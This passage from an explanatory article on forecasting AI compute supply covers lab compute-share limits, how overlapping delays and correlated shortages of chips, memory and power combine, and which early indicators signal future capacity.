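share after t years = share today × (a ÷ b)ᵗ

Epoch AI's illustration starts with a combined share of 20 percent for the top two labs, with their compute growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold. The last column instead uses 2.5-fold growth for the world, the recent rate for newly added capacity:

| End of year | World grows 3-fold | World grows 2.5-fold |
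|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 32% |
| 2027 | 36% | 51% |
| 2028 | 47% | 82% |
| 2029 | 63% | Impossible |
| 2030 | 84% | Impossible |

Between 2029 and 2031, the labs would no longer be able to grow by taking a larger share of the industry's compute. In practice this would happen sooner, because other companies hold much of the remaining compute under long contracts and Google and Meta want it too. After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the industry's capital spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI suggests that this spending will be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

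The size of a training run depends on one more share:

compute for one run = world stock × lab's share × part used for the run × running time

A lab can raise its share of the chip stock and the fraction of that share it uses for training, but neither can exceed 100 percent. These shares affect how soon a run of a given size is possible. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by the end of 2027 if the US government pooled private companies' compute and invested on the scale of the Apollo programme. The 2024 study expected a single company with about a quarter of the chips to manage a run of that size by 2030.

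### Overlapping delays and simultaneous shortages

Suppose power for a new site will be 18 months late, the chips 12 months and the building 9 months. The site will open 18 months late, because the company waits for all three at the same time. A forecaster who adds the three delays together would wrongly predict 39 months. A forecaster who looks only at power gets the right delay but overestimates the benefit of fixing it. If the power arrives on time, the site opens only 6 months sooner, because the chips are still 12 months late.

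Shortages can have the opposite effect. Suppose an industry plans to add 10 gigawatts in a year, and each gigawatt needs chips, memory and power. Each input has a 70 percent chance of being sufficient and a 30 percent chance of being enough for only 6 gigawatts.

| Method | Expected new capacity |
|---|---|
| Look at one input and ignore the others | 8.8 GW |
| Take the lowest of the three, if shortages are independent | 7.4 GW |
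| Take the lowest of the three, if shortages always coincide | 8.8 GW |
| Reduce the total once for each input | 6.8 GW |

If chips, memory and power each have a 70 percent chance of supporting 10 gigawatts and a 30 percent chance of supporting only 6, the expected capacity based on any one input is 8.8 gigawatts. But a shortage of any input limits the total. If the shortages are independent, there is only a 34 percent chance that all three inputs will support 10 gigawatts, so the expected capacity is 7.4 gigawatts. Separate reports on chips, memory and power could each be right to predict 8.8 gigawatts, but that figure would be too high for the industry as a whole.

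The last row has the opposite error. It cuts the total by 12 percent three times, but a memory shortage doesn't reduce the total any further at a site that has no power.

Shortages of different inputs are probably partly correlated, because a boom in orders strains every supplier at once, while a faulty circuit board or a blocked pipeline affects only one. The more inputs a project needs, the more likely it is that at least one will fall short. If a project needs ten independent inputs and each has a 90 percent chance of being sufficient, the chance that all ten are sufficient is 35 percent.

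Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same shortage several times. Late GPUs, processors and network switches may all result from a lack of N3 wafers. Adding N3 capacity would then help with all three.

### Signs to watch

Some evidence of future compute appears years ahead, and some only once the chips are about to run:

| Indicator | What it helps to forecast | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
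| Cleanroom starts | Logic and memory chips | About 2–5 years |
| Turbine orders | On-site power | Up to 5 years for large turbines |
| Data-centre construction starts | Halls with power | 1–3.6 years to a gigawatt |
| HBM contracts | The number of accelerators | About 1–2 years |
| Accelerator sales | Running compute | About 3–6 months |
| Energised megawatts | Where chips can run now | Months at most |

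The start of cleanroom construction is hard to fake, because a company has to pour a lot of concrete. A cleanroom can't produce chips until it has machines, so orders for chipmaking machines are a useful second check. Turbine orders give the longest warning, but they are easier to cancel, and a developer may use a turbine for something other than AI.

*AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) counts more than 23 gigawatts of IT capacity under construction worldwide, though this includes ordinary data centres. Adding up the sites in a database is a risky way to measure growth. Epoch AI reports that the first 13 sites in its database held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, and that by September 2026 its 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent. Much of the increase in the database's total came from finding more sites.

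HBM contracts are probably the best guide to the year ahead, since buyers can't make more accelerators than they have memory for. Buyers with contracts for 2027 already know roughly how much memory they will get, but outsiders know less because the companies rarely publish volumes. A rise in contract value can also reflect higher prices rather than more memory. Capital spending can rise with prices too, and Axios notes that some of it goes to leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

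Accelerator sales allow more precise forecasts of computing capacity, but with less lead time. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing capacity equal to 2 million H100s and twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Most of these TPUs should be running by the spring of 2027, but the delay between shipment and use varies. Epoch AI notes that the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025.

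Energised megawatts are most useful beside accelerator sales, because a widening gap between the two suggests whether chips or power is becoming the limit.

A new announcement should hardly change a forecast for the next two years. If TSMC announced another N3 fab in December 2026 and built it in 20 months, as it plans to do in Tainan, volume production would start in August 2028. The first accelerators from that fab would reach data centres in early 2029.
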